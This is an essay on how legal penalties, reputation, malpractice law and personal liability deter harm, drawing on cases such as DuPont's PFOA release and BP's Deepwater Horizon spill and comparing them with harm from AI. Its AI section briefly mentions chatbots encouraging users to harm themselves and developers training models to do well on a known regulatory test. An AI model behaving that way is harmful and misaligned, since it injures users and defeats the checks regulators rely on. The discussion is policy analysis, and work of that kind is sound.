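Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005) that bad publicity added little to polluters' legal penalties. They studied violations by publicly traded American companies between 1980 and 2000. When the news came out, a company's market value typically fell by about as much as it went on to pay in fines, damages and clean-up costs, with little further loss from customers or suppliers leaving.

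So shareholders bore the legal penalty but almost no further loss, probably because pollution mostly harms people who aren't the company's customers. Shapira and Zingales cite a later survey by Karpoff in which companies that wronged the people they did business with suffered much more damage to their reputations than companies that harmed outsiders.

### Compulsory insurance for Texas oil and gas producers

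Fines and reputation do little to restrain a company with few assets. In 2001 Texas required oil and gas producers to buy private insurance for environmental damage beyond what they could pay for themselves. The American Economic Association, summarising research on the law, explains that insurers base premiums on a producer's safety record and its ability to pay for damage. Careless small producers therefore had to pay in advance for some of the risk they had previously left to others.

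Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the change to measure the effect of the old protection. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially, and their output fell. Larger producers with better records took over most of the lost output. Some high-cost production ended, and Boomhower thinks its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit. These results fit Shavell's prediction that companies with little to lose will take too little care and do too much of a risky activity.

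Texas producers behaved better after losing some liability protection, which complements Akey and Appel's evidence from *Bestfoods* that plants took fewer precautions when their parent companies gained it. But the Texas law also changed which companies produced oil, so the improvement doesn't reflect extra care alone.

The requirement did not completely solve the problem. Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026) describes how the bankruptcy of Heritage Standard, a Texas oil producer, left the public looking for money to repair the damage. "If the money is gone, the money is gone," said Kelli Norfleet, a restructuring lawyer who was not involved.

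### The decline in federal enforcement since 2025

All these results depend on companies expecting the authorities to act, and federal enforcement has recently become much weaker by several measures. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), a campaign group, counted 40 settlements of federal lawsuits against polluters in 2025, compared with 186 in 2013. *Making America Polluted Again* (Sellers, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) found that the government started fewer civil court cases in 2025 than under any other administration in 20 years. Inspections under the main law on toxic chemicals fell 36% in a year.

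The EPA disputes that enforcement has collapsed, pointing to more than 2,300 concluded civil cases and nearly $600 million in civil penalties. But Earthjustice's *The Laws Still Exist, the Consequences Don’t* reports that the Justice Department filed settlements worth $590 million in the first 19 days of 2025, before the change of president, and that the new administration imposed only $15.1 million in the months that followed. EDGI's *EPA’s Enforcement Report Press Release*, an annotated version of the agency's announcement, counts 3,288 administrative cases in the administration's first year, of which 2,257 carried no federal penalty.

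This is partly deliberate. In December 2025 the EPA told staff to put compliance first, which Inside Climate News' *Under Trump, EPA’s Enforcement of Environmental Laws Collapses, Report Finds* describes as working with suspected violators before starting any formal action. In Bloomberg Law's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*, the agency's enforcement chief says that the aim is to bring companies into compliance quickly and that the policy is working.

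The mills that Shimshack and Ward studied did not respond to formal actions without fines, and the effect of a fine fell by more than half in its second year. Help and advice may still be enough for a company that broke a rule by mistake, but if today's factories behave like those mills, violations should be rising. Researchers will need several years of discharge data to tell whether they are, and fewer inspections will make those data less reliable.

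### DuPont and C8

DuPont's release of the chemical PFOA, or C8, is probably the critics' best example. The company used PFOA to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. From 1951 to 2003 the plant released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the air, the Ohio River and landfills, from which it leached into drinking water. PFOA doesn't break down in nature, and it accumulates in human blood.

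Shapira and Zingales used thousands of internal documents disclosed in lawsuits to reconstruct what DuPont knew about PFOA. By the early 1960s, the company's chief toxicologist had found that the chemical enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981, after its supplier, 3M, reported birth defects in rats, DuPont monitored the babies of seven women who worked with PFOA. Two of the babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the plant's neighbours.

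In 1984 DuPont found PFOA in local tap water, and the heads of its business units met to discuss what to do. They could stop using the chemical, install an incinerator to reduce emissions, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping. The executives carried on, and the company more than doubled production.

According to the meeting's memo, the incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales converted these and the other sums into their value in 1984.

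| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profit from using PFOA | About $1.1bn |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 neighbours | $369m |
| Legal payments DuPont later made | About $100m |
| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8m |

The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It counts only six diseases that an independent science panel linked to PFOA, and leaves out environmental damage and everyone living farther away. Even so, the incinerator would have cost about a twentieth of the estimated harm, and it would have allowed Teflon production to continue without polluting the water.

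DuPont's own calculation was different. If π is the chance that the company would be caught and made to pay, skipping the incinerator saved money as long as

$18.8m > π × $100m,

which means a chance below about 19%. The legal payments in this sum were far from trivial, at roughly $1.1 billion by 2017. But DuPont made most of them so late that they counted for little in 1984. At the interest rate of 9.8% that Shapira and Zingales use, the $670 million that the company agreed to pay in 2017 was worth only about $31 million. The $470 million or so from 2005 was worth more, about $66 million, because it came 12 years earlier. Had every payment arrived ten years sooner, their total value in 1984 would have been $255 million, and skipping the incinerator would have paid only if the chance of being caught was below 7.4%.

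Nobody knows what chance the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it was probably below 19% because DuPont's eventual liability depended on several pieces of bad luck for the company:

- A farming family whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a skilled lawyer who normally defended chemical companies.
- DuPont's managers and lawyers wrote candid emails before they understood that opponents could obtain them.
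- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people who had been exposed to a toxic substance sue for medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- The plaintiffs' lawyers spent $70 million of settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which made it possible to link PFOA to disease.

Four independent events with a 50% chance each would all occur about 6% of the time. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because other lawyers or scientists might have exposed the pollution another way.

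The 19% threshold also depends on other assumptions. The $18.8 million appears to cover running the incinerator forever. If DuPont had run it only until it stopped using PFOA in 2013, the cost would have been about $15 million and the threshold about 15%. But the calculation also assumes the incinerator would have prevented all the later payments, although DuPont had already been polluting for 33 years. If it had prevented only half of them, the threshold would have doubled. Payments since 2017 make little difference. In 2023 DuPont and two companies that had split from it agreed to pay American water systems $1.185 billion over PFOA and related chemicals. That adds about $31 million in 1984 terms.

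The documents do not prove that executives made this calculation. The 1984 memo recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, though it left out important evidence. Shapira and Zingales therefore show that polluting was probably profitable, not that DuPont knowingly chose to harm people for profit. Still, company insiders called PFOA its "number one legal issue", and when DuPont's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

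Regulators were poorly placed to intervene. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped shape, treated chemicals already in use as safe unless the EPA had evidence of substantial risk, and that evidence was in DuPont's files. DuPont reported PFOA under several names. When it found the chemical in the surrounding area at levels above its own limit of 1 part per billion, it worked on revising the limit. A team it had appointed jointly with the state regulator later raised the limit to 150 parts per billion.

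Delay protected the executives too. By 2003, when the national press took up the story, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched two news databases and found no sign that the scandal had harmed the reputations of the executives responsible.

The lawsuits probably helped to end the pollution, but the largest payment came too late to contribute. DuPont joined an EPA programme in 2006 to phase out PFOA by 2015, and it stopped using the chemical soon after the science panel reported in 2012. It agreed to the $670 million settlement four years later.

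A larger penalty would have raised DuPont's expected liability, but it would also have given the company more reason to conceal the evidence. The paper mills could conceal much less because they had to measure and report their discharges every month. This may be why fines averaging $48,000 changed the mills' behaviour, while the prospect of a much larger liability did not change DuPont's.

### BP's bill for Deepwater Horizon

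On 20 April 2010 a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and about 3 million barrels of oil escaped into the sea. BP could not hide the spill, and it began paying within weeks.

BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and other crimes and agreed to pay $4 billion to end the criminal case. A federal judge found the company grossly negligent, and in 2015 it agreed to a $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government and five states. The settlement included a $5.5 billion civil penalty, the largest ever under US environmental law. BP has put its total cost, including the clean-up and private claims, at more than $65 billion.

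BP replaced its chief executive, gave a new safety division power to intervene in operations, and accepted outside monitors. By its own count, its most serious leaks and similar accidents fell from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2013. Four of its largest rivals also responded, announcing in July 2010 that they would spend $1 billion on equipment to contain deep-water blowouts.

It is hard to say how much of this the bill caused. BP sold many refineries and oilfields to raise money, so it had fewer places where accidents could happen. The government temporarily barred it from new federal contracts and tightened the rules for everyone drilling offshore. The deaths may also have changed the risks managers and workers would accept. BP did not give up deep-water drilling in the Gulf, but a penalty can make drilling safer without stopping it.

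BP's record before the blowout is less encouraging. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and BP paid a $50 million criminal fine, other penalties and more than $1 billion in compensation. It promised to improve safety, but American inspectors fined it again in 2009 for failing to correct hazards at the same refinery.

The blowout also doesn't look like the result of a sound calculation that safety cost too much. On the day of the accident, BP sent home a crew that could have tested the cement sealing the well. Congressional investigators put the price of the test at about $128,000, and half a day of lost drilling time might have brought the total to $600,000. With a loss of $65 billion at stake, the test would have been worth paying for if it reduced the chance of a blowout by just 1 in 100,000.

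BP could not have known in advance how large the bill would be, and federal law capped some damages from an offshore spill at $75 million unless the company was grossly negligent or broke safety rules. But even a loss a tenth the size of the actual bill would have justified the test if testing cut the risk by 1 in 10,000. The people on the rig were behind schedule and believed the cement had held. The threat of a huge bill can't improve a decision if the people making it think the accident won't happen.

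### Comparing pollution with harm from AI

A chatbot that encourages users to harm themselves resembles the paper mills in some ways. A regulator could send a model the same thousand test conversations every month, set a limit on dangerous replies, and fine the developer for exceeding it. Developers could run the tests themselves and report the results, with criminal penalties for lying, as the mills did. The few leading developers also watch one another closely, so a fine against one might influence them all.

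But agreeing on the limit would be harder for AI, because a reply that is harmless to one user may be dangerous to another, while a pound of a chemical is the same from any factory. The New Mexico judge who compared Meta to a polluting factory had no measurement of the harm Meta caused, and relied on a contested expert estimate of how many children it affected. Models also change every few months, and their developers could train them to do well on a known test.

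The EPA's way of calculating benefit would also need to change. Suppose a developer skips a safety test that costs $5 million and takes two months, and the earlier release brings in an extra $100 million in profit. Counting only delayed and avoided costs, as BEN does, would put the benefit at about $5 million. Most of the gain is the kind of competitive advantage that BEN leaves out. To include it, a regulator would have to estimate what the developer would have earned if it had waited.

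Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots have some advantages over the case against DuPont. The harm is severe and sudden, and the conversations are often still on the victim's phone. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI about four months after he died, whereas DuPont's neighbours took half a century to discover what was in their water. The victims are often the company's customers, so its reputation may also suffer more than a polluter's would.

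Other AI harms are more like those from C8. If years of relying on chatbots made people lonelier or worse at their jobs, each person's loss would be hard to separate from the rest of their life, and the best evidence might be in the developer's usage data. Shapira and Zingales conclude that concern for reputation is a weak deterrent when harm is delayed, dispersed and uncertain, and liability has much the same weakness. The developer might also prefer not to study these effects, since the results could later be used in court.

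Deterrence is even harder when the harm has no precedent. The mills learned from fines on their neighbours, and the EPA could treat a factory more harshly after its first violation. Neither is possible before the first accident of its kind, and if an AI system caused a catastrophe, there might be no second violation to punish. BP had decades of records of earlier blowouts to consult, but the developer of a new kind of AI system has no such record to judge the risk by, so its managers may find it even easier to believe that nothing will go wrong.

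## Are licensed professionals more careful because they answer personally?

A doctor who injures a patient through carelessness may face a lawsuit, lose the right to practise and, in rare cases, go to prison. If a chatbot's bad advice injures someone, the company behind it mainly risks losing money. Critics of AI companies often draw this contrast, which assumes that personal liability makes people more careful. Researchers have tested that assumption on doctors for decades, with mixed results.

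| What a doctor can lose | Nearest equivalent for a company |
|---|---|
| Licence to practise | A ban on one product, while the company sells others |
| Livelihood, after a decade of training | Profit, while staff and shareholders can move elsewhere |
| Name, with a record that follows the doctor to each new job | A brand, which the company can change |
| Liberty | None, because a company can't go to prison |

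### Lawsuits, complaints and prosecutions

*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) lists four things a patient must prove in a malpractice suit: that the doctor had a duty to treat them, that the doctor fell short of professional standards, that this caused an injury, and that the injury led to a loss a court can compensate. About 31% of American doctors have faced such a suit at some point, but more than 70% of the suits end without payment. When an insurer does pay, it must report the doctor to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals have to check before appointing a doctor.

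A patient can file a licensing complaint with a state medical board for free, but won't receive compensation. The board can restrict or revoke the doctor's licence, though the Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) shows that few complaints lead to either.

| Stage | Number in 2024–25 |
|---|---|
| Complaints received | 9,707 |
| Complaints sent for investigation | 1,012 |
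| Cases referred to the state Attorney General | 445 |
| Formal accusations | 239 |
| Licences revoked or surrendered | 84 |
| Doctors put on probation | 116 |
| Public reprimands | 97 |

These are totals for one year, so they don't follow the same complaints from start to finish. Many complaints were also outside the board's powers or duplicated others. A case that took the average time at every stage, including an investigation by sworn officers, would last more than three years.

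To convict a doctor of a crime, a prosecutor usually has to prove recklessness or gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. In 2011, for example, a jury convicted Michael Jackson's doctor of involuntary manslaughter for giving him a surgical anaesthetic at home to help him sleep. Such cases are rare. California has about 155,000 licensed doctors, and its medical board referred 27 cases of all kinds for criminal action in 2024–25.

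### Who pays for malpractice

Doctors seldom pay malpractice awards themselves. Most have insurance, and awards rarely exceed what it covers. Employers often buy the policy or pay the claim, and according to *Advancing Medical Regulation*, 74% of American doctors are now employees.

A careless doctor may not even pay more for insurance. According to *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), a doctor's premium doesn't ordinarily rise after they injure a patient, whereas a driver who causes a crash can expect to pay more. Claims against any one doctor are so infrequent that insurers find it hard to base a price on them.

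Suppose an obstetrician could prevent $20,000 of expected claims a year by spending $5,000 worth of time on extra checks. The insurer would save $20,000, but the obstetrician's premium would stay the same, so she would be $5,000 worse off. A hospital that insures itself would keep the whole saving, which gives it a reason to insist on the checks.

Doctors are therefore shielded from the financial loss, much like an engineer whose employer pays the damages. They still lose time, sleep and sometimes their reputation when a patient sues, which might be enough to make them more careful.

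### Does malpractice law improve care?

Mello and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 37 studies published or released between 1990 and 2019. Most of the studies checked whether patients did better in places or periods with more malpractice liability.

| Outcome | Studies | No evidence that liability helped | Some evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care in pregnancy and childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
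| Deaths among other patients | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as surgical complications | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Some studies appear in more than one row. Even the positive results were often inconsistent. One study of births found a significant benefit in only 2 of the 23 statistical models it tried. In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial published with the review, Sage and Underhill (2020) call the review rigorous but point out the limits of the research it covers.

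Nearly all the studies compared more liability with less, so they can't show what would happen with none. The exception comes from American military hospitals, where service members on active duty could not sue over their treatment but their families could. Michael Frakes, who also worked on the review, and Jonathan Gruber found that doctors spent about 5% less on inpatients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to those patients' health. But the families' lawsuits are against the government, so the comparison shows what happened when patients couldn't sue the doctors' employer. It is weaker evidence about doctors who are defendants themselves.

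### The size of the award and the standard of care

Most of this research has looked at changes in how much a losing defendant owes. Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, suggest that what the law requires of doctors may matter more.

Malpractice law usually judges a doctor by what other doctors customarily do. Common practice is therefore a much stronger defence for doctors than it was for the tugboat owner without a radio. If few doctors take a precaution, a doctor can skip it without being negligent, and larger awards do little to change that.

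Frakes and Jena used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 to compare two kinds of reform. Some states capped damages for pain and suffering, which lowered the cost of losing a case. Others began judging doctors by a national standard instead of local custom. In states where care had been worse than average, this raised the standard doctors had to meet.

| Measure | Change after a cap on damages | Change after a national standard, in states with poor initial results |
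|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | +0.8% | −7.6% |
| Avoidable hospital stays | +0.3% | −47.4% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −2.2% | −12.6% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −1.2% | −40.3% |

If the threat of large awards had been keeping patients safe, deaths and injuries should have risen after the caps. The changes were small and statistically insignificant, and the data rule out increases of more than about 7%. Much larger improvements followed the national standard. In states that already had better care, where the new rule arguably lowered the standard, Frakes and Jena found no consistent decline in care.

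The exact size of the improvements is uncertain. Adjusting for other differences and trends between states lowered the estimated fall in avoidable hospital stays to 22% and raised the estimated fall in injuries to mothers to 29%. States with unusually bad results might also have improved without reform, but the gap began to close only after the law changed.

This matters for AI because developers don't yet have settled norms of careful practice. If courts judge each developer by what the others do, and all of them skip a safety test, raising damages may achieve less than a clear rule requiring the test.

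### The evidence that damage caps harm patients

Zabinski and Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, reached a less reassuring conclusion about damage caps. They used hospital records from 1999 to 2010 to compare five states that introduced caps during that period with states that didn't change their laws. They combined 22 measures of patient safety because any one kind of accident is too rare to show a clear trend.

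*The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) reports that, in a 2020 version of the study, malpractice payments per doctor fell by 31% after the caps, and preventable injuries and other adverse events rose by 16%. The published version of the study found an increase in certain non-fatal events but no clear effect on deaths.

Needleman considers this the best study of the question and criticises the review by Mello and colleagues for relying on statistical significance. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so a long list of insignificant results doesn't prove liability is useless. He adds that nearly all the estimates from reforms that reduced liability are consistent with worse care, but this is a weak test because an imprecise estimate can be equally consistent with better care.

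Mello and colleagues found no obvious flaw in Zabinski and Black's work apart from its narrow focus on caps. But something else may have changed in those five states at about the same time, and with so few states it is hard to tell.

The two studies' results on injuries to mothers, which both measured, differ less than their conclusions suggest. Zabinski and Black found a 7% rise in one type of injury to mothers. Frakes and Jena's best estimate is a 2.2% fall in injuries to mothers, but their margin of error extends to a 5.7% rise.

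Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 findings on malpractice reform and concluded that caps on damages generally don't make patients worse off. A hospital association funded their work, and hospitals benefit from caps. Two of the studies they included, one of them by Zabinski and Black, found harm outside childbirth. The evidence as a whole is consistent with a moderate effect on non-fatal injuries, but makes a large effect on deaths unlikely.

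### The doctors with several claims

Paid malpractice claims are concentrated among a small group of doctors. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert et al., 2016) analysed 66,426 claims paid on behalf of 54,099 American doctors from 2005 to 2014. About 1% of all doctors had at least two paid claims, and they accounted for 32% of the total. If the claims had been spread among doctors at random, doctors with more than one claim would have accounted for only about 7%.

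Some of this reflects the type of work. Neurosurgeons, for instance, were four times as likely as psychiatrists to have another paid claim. But past claims predicted future ones even after Studdert and colleagues adjusted for such differences. A doctor who already had three paid claims had a 24% chance of another within two years.

Three malpractice payments had evidently not solved the problem for many of these doctors. The payments may still have made them more careful than they would otherwise have been, but the data can't show this. The EPA fines repeat polluters more for each further violation. Malpractice insurers seldom raise an individual doctor's premiums in this way, which leaves licensing boards to deal with doctors who have repeated claims.

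### How often licensing boards act

No insurer can replace a lost licence, so the threat of losing one could deter doctors even if financial liability doesn't. But state medical boards seldom carry out that threat. In *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Oshel and Steinbrook counted 1,196 serious actions in the United States in 2023, down from 1,489 in 2017. They classed an action as serious if it clearly affected the doctor's ability to practise, as a suspension does. From 2021 to 2023, boards took an average of 0.81 serious actions a year for every 1,000 doctors.

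Ohio's board took serious action almost 11 times as often as the board in neighbouring Indiana, and Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think Ohio's doctors are 11 times worse. A doctor's chance of punishment seems to depend heavily on which board is in charge, so a low rate may not mean that few doctors deserve to lose their licence.

California's figures allow a rough estimate of the deterrent. In 2024–25, 126 doctors had their licence revoked or surrendered it, including those who broke the terms of their probation. Only 44 of these cases concerned gross negligence or incompetence, while others involved drugs, fraud or sexual misconduct. A doctor's yearly chance of losing a licence over bad care was therefore about 1 in 3,500. If losing it would cost $3 million in future earnings, the expected loss is only about $850 a year.

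A dangerous doctor faces a higher risk than the average one, and most people fear ruin more than this figure implies. Doctors may also overestimate their risk. But boards may not make up for the weakness of malpractice law. Boards also depend on learning about mistakes, and fear of punishment can make that harder.

### Defensive medicine and hidden mistakes

Doctors who fear a lawsuit may protect themselves in ways that don't protect the patient, such as ordering unnecessary tests or turning away patients who are likely to do badly. This is called defensive medicine. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* describes a survey of 282 doctors who had recently faced claims. About 36% said they now ordered more tests, 22% avoided certain patients and 20% avoided certain procedures.

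Doctors' reports about themselves may not match what they do. The military study supports their reports, since doctors ordered fewer diagnostic procedures for patients who couldn't sue. But research on damage caps has conflicting results, and one study found that spending on scans for older patients rose after states introduced caps. Doctors who fear being sued more than they fear a large award have little reason to become less cautious when only the award gets smaller.

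Punishment also gives people a reason to hide mistakes. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught admitted the error immediately. The hospital settled with the family but didn't report the error to regulators, who learned of it from an anonymous tip. Vaught lost her licence, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. She received three years' probation. The hospital faced no criminal charge, although Vaught said nurses there routinely overrode the safeguards on the electronic cabinet from which she took the drug. Nursing organisations warned that the verdict would discourage others from being honest.

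Aviation has tried to avoid this problem. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning others.

The United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation safety in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the aviation regulator learns of it from another source. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than 2 million reports.

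Nobody can say how many lives this has saved, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to care about safety, since they are on the plane. But the system shows that an industry can forgive honest mistakes while still punishing recklessness. Some hospitals have adopted a related approach. They tell patients about an error, investigate it quickly and offer compensation if the care was substandard. Mello and colleagues think this could even strengthen deterrence, because more patients injured by negligence would be paid.

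### Engineers and drivers

Engineers who design buildings and bridges can also lose their licence. In 1981 two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The engineers had approved a change that doubled the load on a critical joint, without checking whether the joint could bear it. Missouri revoked the licences of two of them, though prosecutors brought no charges. Engineers are personally responsible under this system because a named engineer must seal the plans. But most states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, and the people who build AI models rarely hold a licence.

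Drivers have the most at stake. A careless driver risks being injured, paying a higher insurance premium, losing their licence and going to prison, yet about 40,000 people die on American roads every year. Many of these deaths happen because a driver is tired, distracted or has been drinking, and isn't weighing up the consequences.

### When a doctor relies on AI

If a hospital gives part of a doctor's work to an AI system, that part no longer puts anyone's licence at risk. A regulator might order the system off the market, but that is more like a product recall than the end of a career. The doctor who supervises the system can still be blamed, though. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) notes that American malpractice law generally holds the doctor liable for negligence even when AI is involved, while the companies that sell the software still face limited liability.

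Courts have decided little so far. In October 2025 an executive at The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that no documented American malpractice case had yet centred on AI. The closest precedents involve other medical software. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, a case about a heart disease prevention program, as an example of how a contract can protect the seller. The court relied on a software licence that left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans.

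Sellers of AI can use the same kind of clause, and many describe their products as aids to a doctor's judgement. They may also be helped by a long-standing rule for drugs and medical devices, which generally lets a manufacturer meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient.

A doctor who relies on AI without checking it may be judged careless, but so may a doctor who doesn't use it once enough colleagues do (Physicians Practice, 2026). In a mock-jury experiment reported in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), participants considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse. They sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had done an AI-assisted double reading than when the radiologist had done a single reading. The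 radiologist missed the same bleed in both versions, so the verdict depended partly on a routine that in practice a hospital may have chosen.

This gives radiologists a new motive for defensive medicine. If a radiologist dismisses a correct warning, a patient's lawyer can show the jury a record of it. Ordering another scan after a false alarm carries much less legal risk, even if the radiologist is fairly sure the patient is healthy. A model that raises too many false alarms could therefore lead to many unnecessary scans, and its developer would not pay for any of them.

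The developer can also often prevent the harm more easily than the doctor. Suppose a model misses 500 serious findings in 100,000 scans and radiologists catch 400 of them, leaving 100 missed. To cut that to 50, radiologists would have to catch 90% of the model's misses instead of 80%, which is difficult when they check hundreds of mostly correct results. The developer could get the same reduction by halving the model's misses, if radiologists still caught 80% of them. If the doctor is liable and an insurer pays, this improvement saves the developer nothing in damages, but it might win customers if hospitals can tell which model is better.

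The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. This can happen outside medicine too. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

Holding developers liable might also be more effective than holding doctors liable has been. Many medical errors are momentary lapses, which the threat of liability can do little to prevent. A developer decides on a model's design over months, with test results available, and one improvement reaches every patient whose scan the model reads. For similar reasons, Mello and colleagues favour moving malpractice liability from doctors to hospitals, which face more claims, pay for them through their premiums and can change how everyone works.

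## Can the people who run and build AI systems be held personally liable?

Nobody needs a licence to run an AI company or train a model, so executives and engineers have no licence to lose. They can still be held personally liable, mainly in four ways.

| Route | What must be proved | How often it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in the wrong | The person did, ordered or approved the harmful act | Rarely against the heads of large companies |
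| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | The person had the power to prevent or correct a violation and didn't | A few notable convictions since 1943 |
| Directors' duty of oversight | The directors set up no system for monitoring a serious risk, or knowingly ignored its warnings | Courts dismiss most suits, and the rest usually settle |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | The firm broke a rule in the manager's area, and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it | A few fines |

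### Taking part in the wrong

An executive who orders or approves a careless act is personally liable for it, as is the employee who carries it out, but a senior title alone doesn't make someone liable. For example, an injured user may be able to sue a chief executive personally if she launched a chatbot knowing that a safeguard was failing, but probably not if a product manager hid the failure from her.

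In a large company, it is hard to prove who knew what without internal emails and testimony. Plaintiffs also have little reason to sue individuals when the company can pay.

Criminal prosecutors have a reason to charge individuals, because only a person can go to prison, but they often pursue only the company. The law professor Brandon Garrett studied agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which American companies avoided a federal conviction by paying and promising to reform. Prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of those cases.

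### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, American courts can convict an executive who didn't take part in a violation or even know about it. The doctrine began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a company in Buffalo that shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs. The jury convicted him but could not agree on a verdict for the company, and in 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four.

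The Court explained the test more fully in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, warned the company, and found them again. Park said he had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. An executive can avoid conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

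Park's fine was $250, but later penalties were heavier. In 2007 three executives of the company that made OxyContin pleaded guilty to misbranding it and agreed to pay $34.5 million between them. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, each received three months in prison, although they had not admitted knowing the eggs were contaminated.

The doctrine applies only to certain statutes, mostly on food, drugs and pollution, so it doesn't cover AI harm in general. A legislature could extend it by making it an offence to release a powerful model without a required safety test. Prosecutors would then only have to show that the test wasn't done and that the chief executive could have insisted on it.

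### Directors' duty of oversight

Directors of an American company can be liable to the company itself if they fail to watch for serious risks. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, shareholders who sue on the company's behalf must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors either made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting the risk to them or consciously ignored the one they had. The judge in *Caremark*, the 1996 case that established the duty, called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

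Holding directors personally liable has become somewhat easier since 2019, when Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. In 2021 a judge allowed a suit against Boeing's directors over two crashes of its 737 MAX that killed 346 people. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing rather than to the passengers' families.

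OpenAI's main company is incorporated in Delaware, so its directors owe this duty. It would be hard to enforce over an unsafe chatbot, because courts have mostly applied it where a company broke the law, and they are reluctant to second-guess directors who took a lawful business risk. A board that never discussed the safety of its models would be easier to sue than one that discussed it every month and made poor decisions.

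### The UK Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had avoided blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, is meant to prevent this by assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong. It started with banks and now covers most of the financial industry.

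Regulators must approve each senior manager, and the bank must give the regulators a written statement of each manager's responsibilities. If the bank then breaks a rule, the regulator can look up which manager was responsible. The regulator must still prove that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea in 2016.

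In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, because a supplier had told him it was ready and he had not checked properly. An AI executive who accepts a team's word that a model is safe could make the same mistake.

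Such fines are rare. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. A related criminal offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison, covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail. Prosecutors do not appear to have used it.

### When the company pays for the executive

Personal liability can correct a conflict between an executive's interests and the company's. Suppose launching a model two months early would earn a chief executive $3 million in bonuses and add $50 million to the company's expected liability. If she owned 1% of the shares, she would bear about $500,000 of that liability, so she would launch early. If she also faced a 30% chance of a $10 million personal penalty, her expected cost would rise to $3.5 million, more than her bonus, and she would wait.

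A company can change an employee's incentives by threatening to cut her pay or dismiss her. But as Polinsky and Shavell pointed out in 1993, the company can take only a limited amount from her, which may be much less than the harm. The state can add to the threat by penalizing her too.

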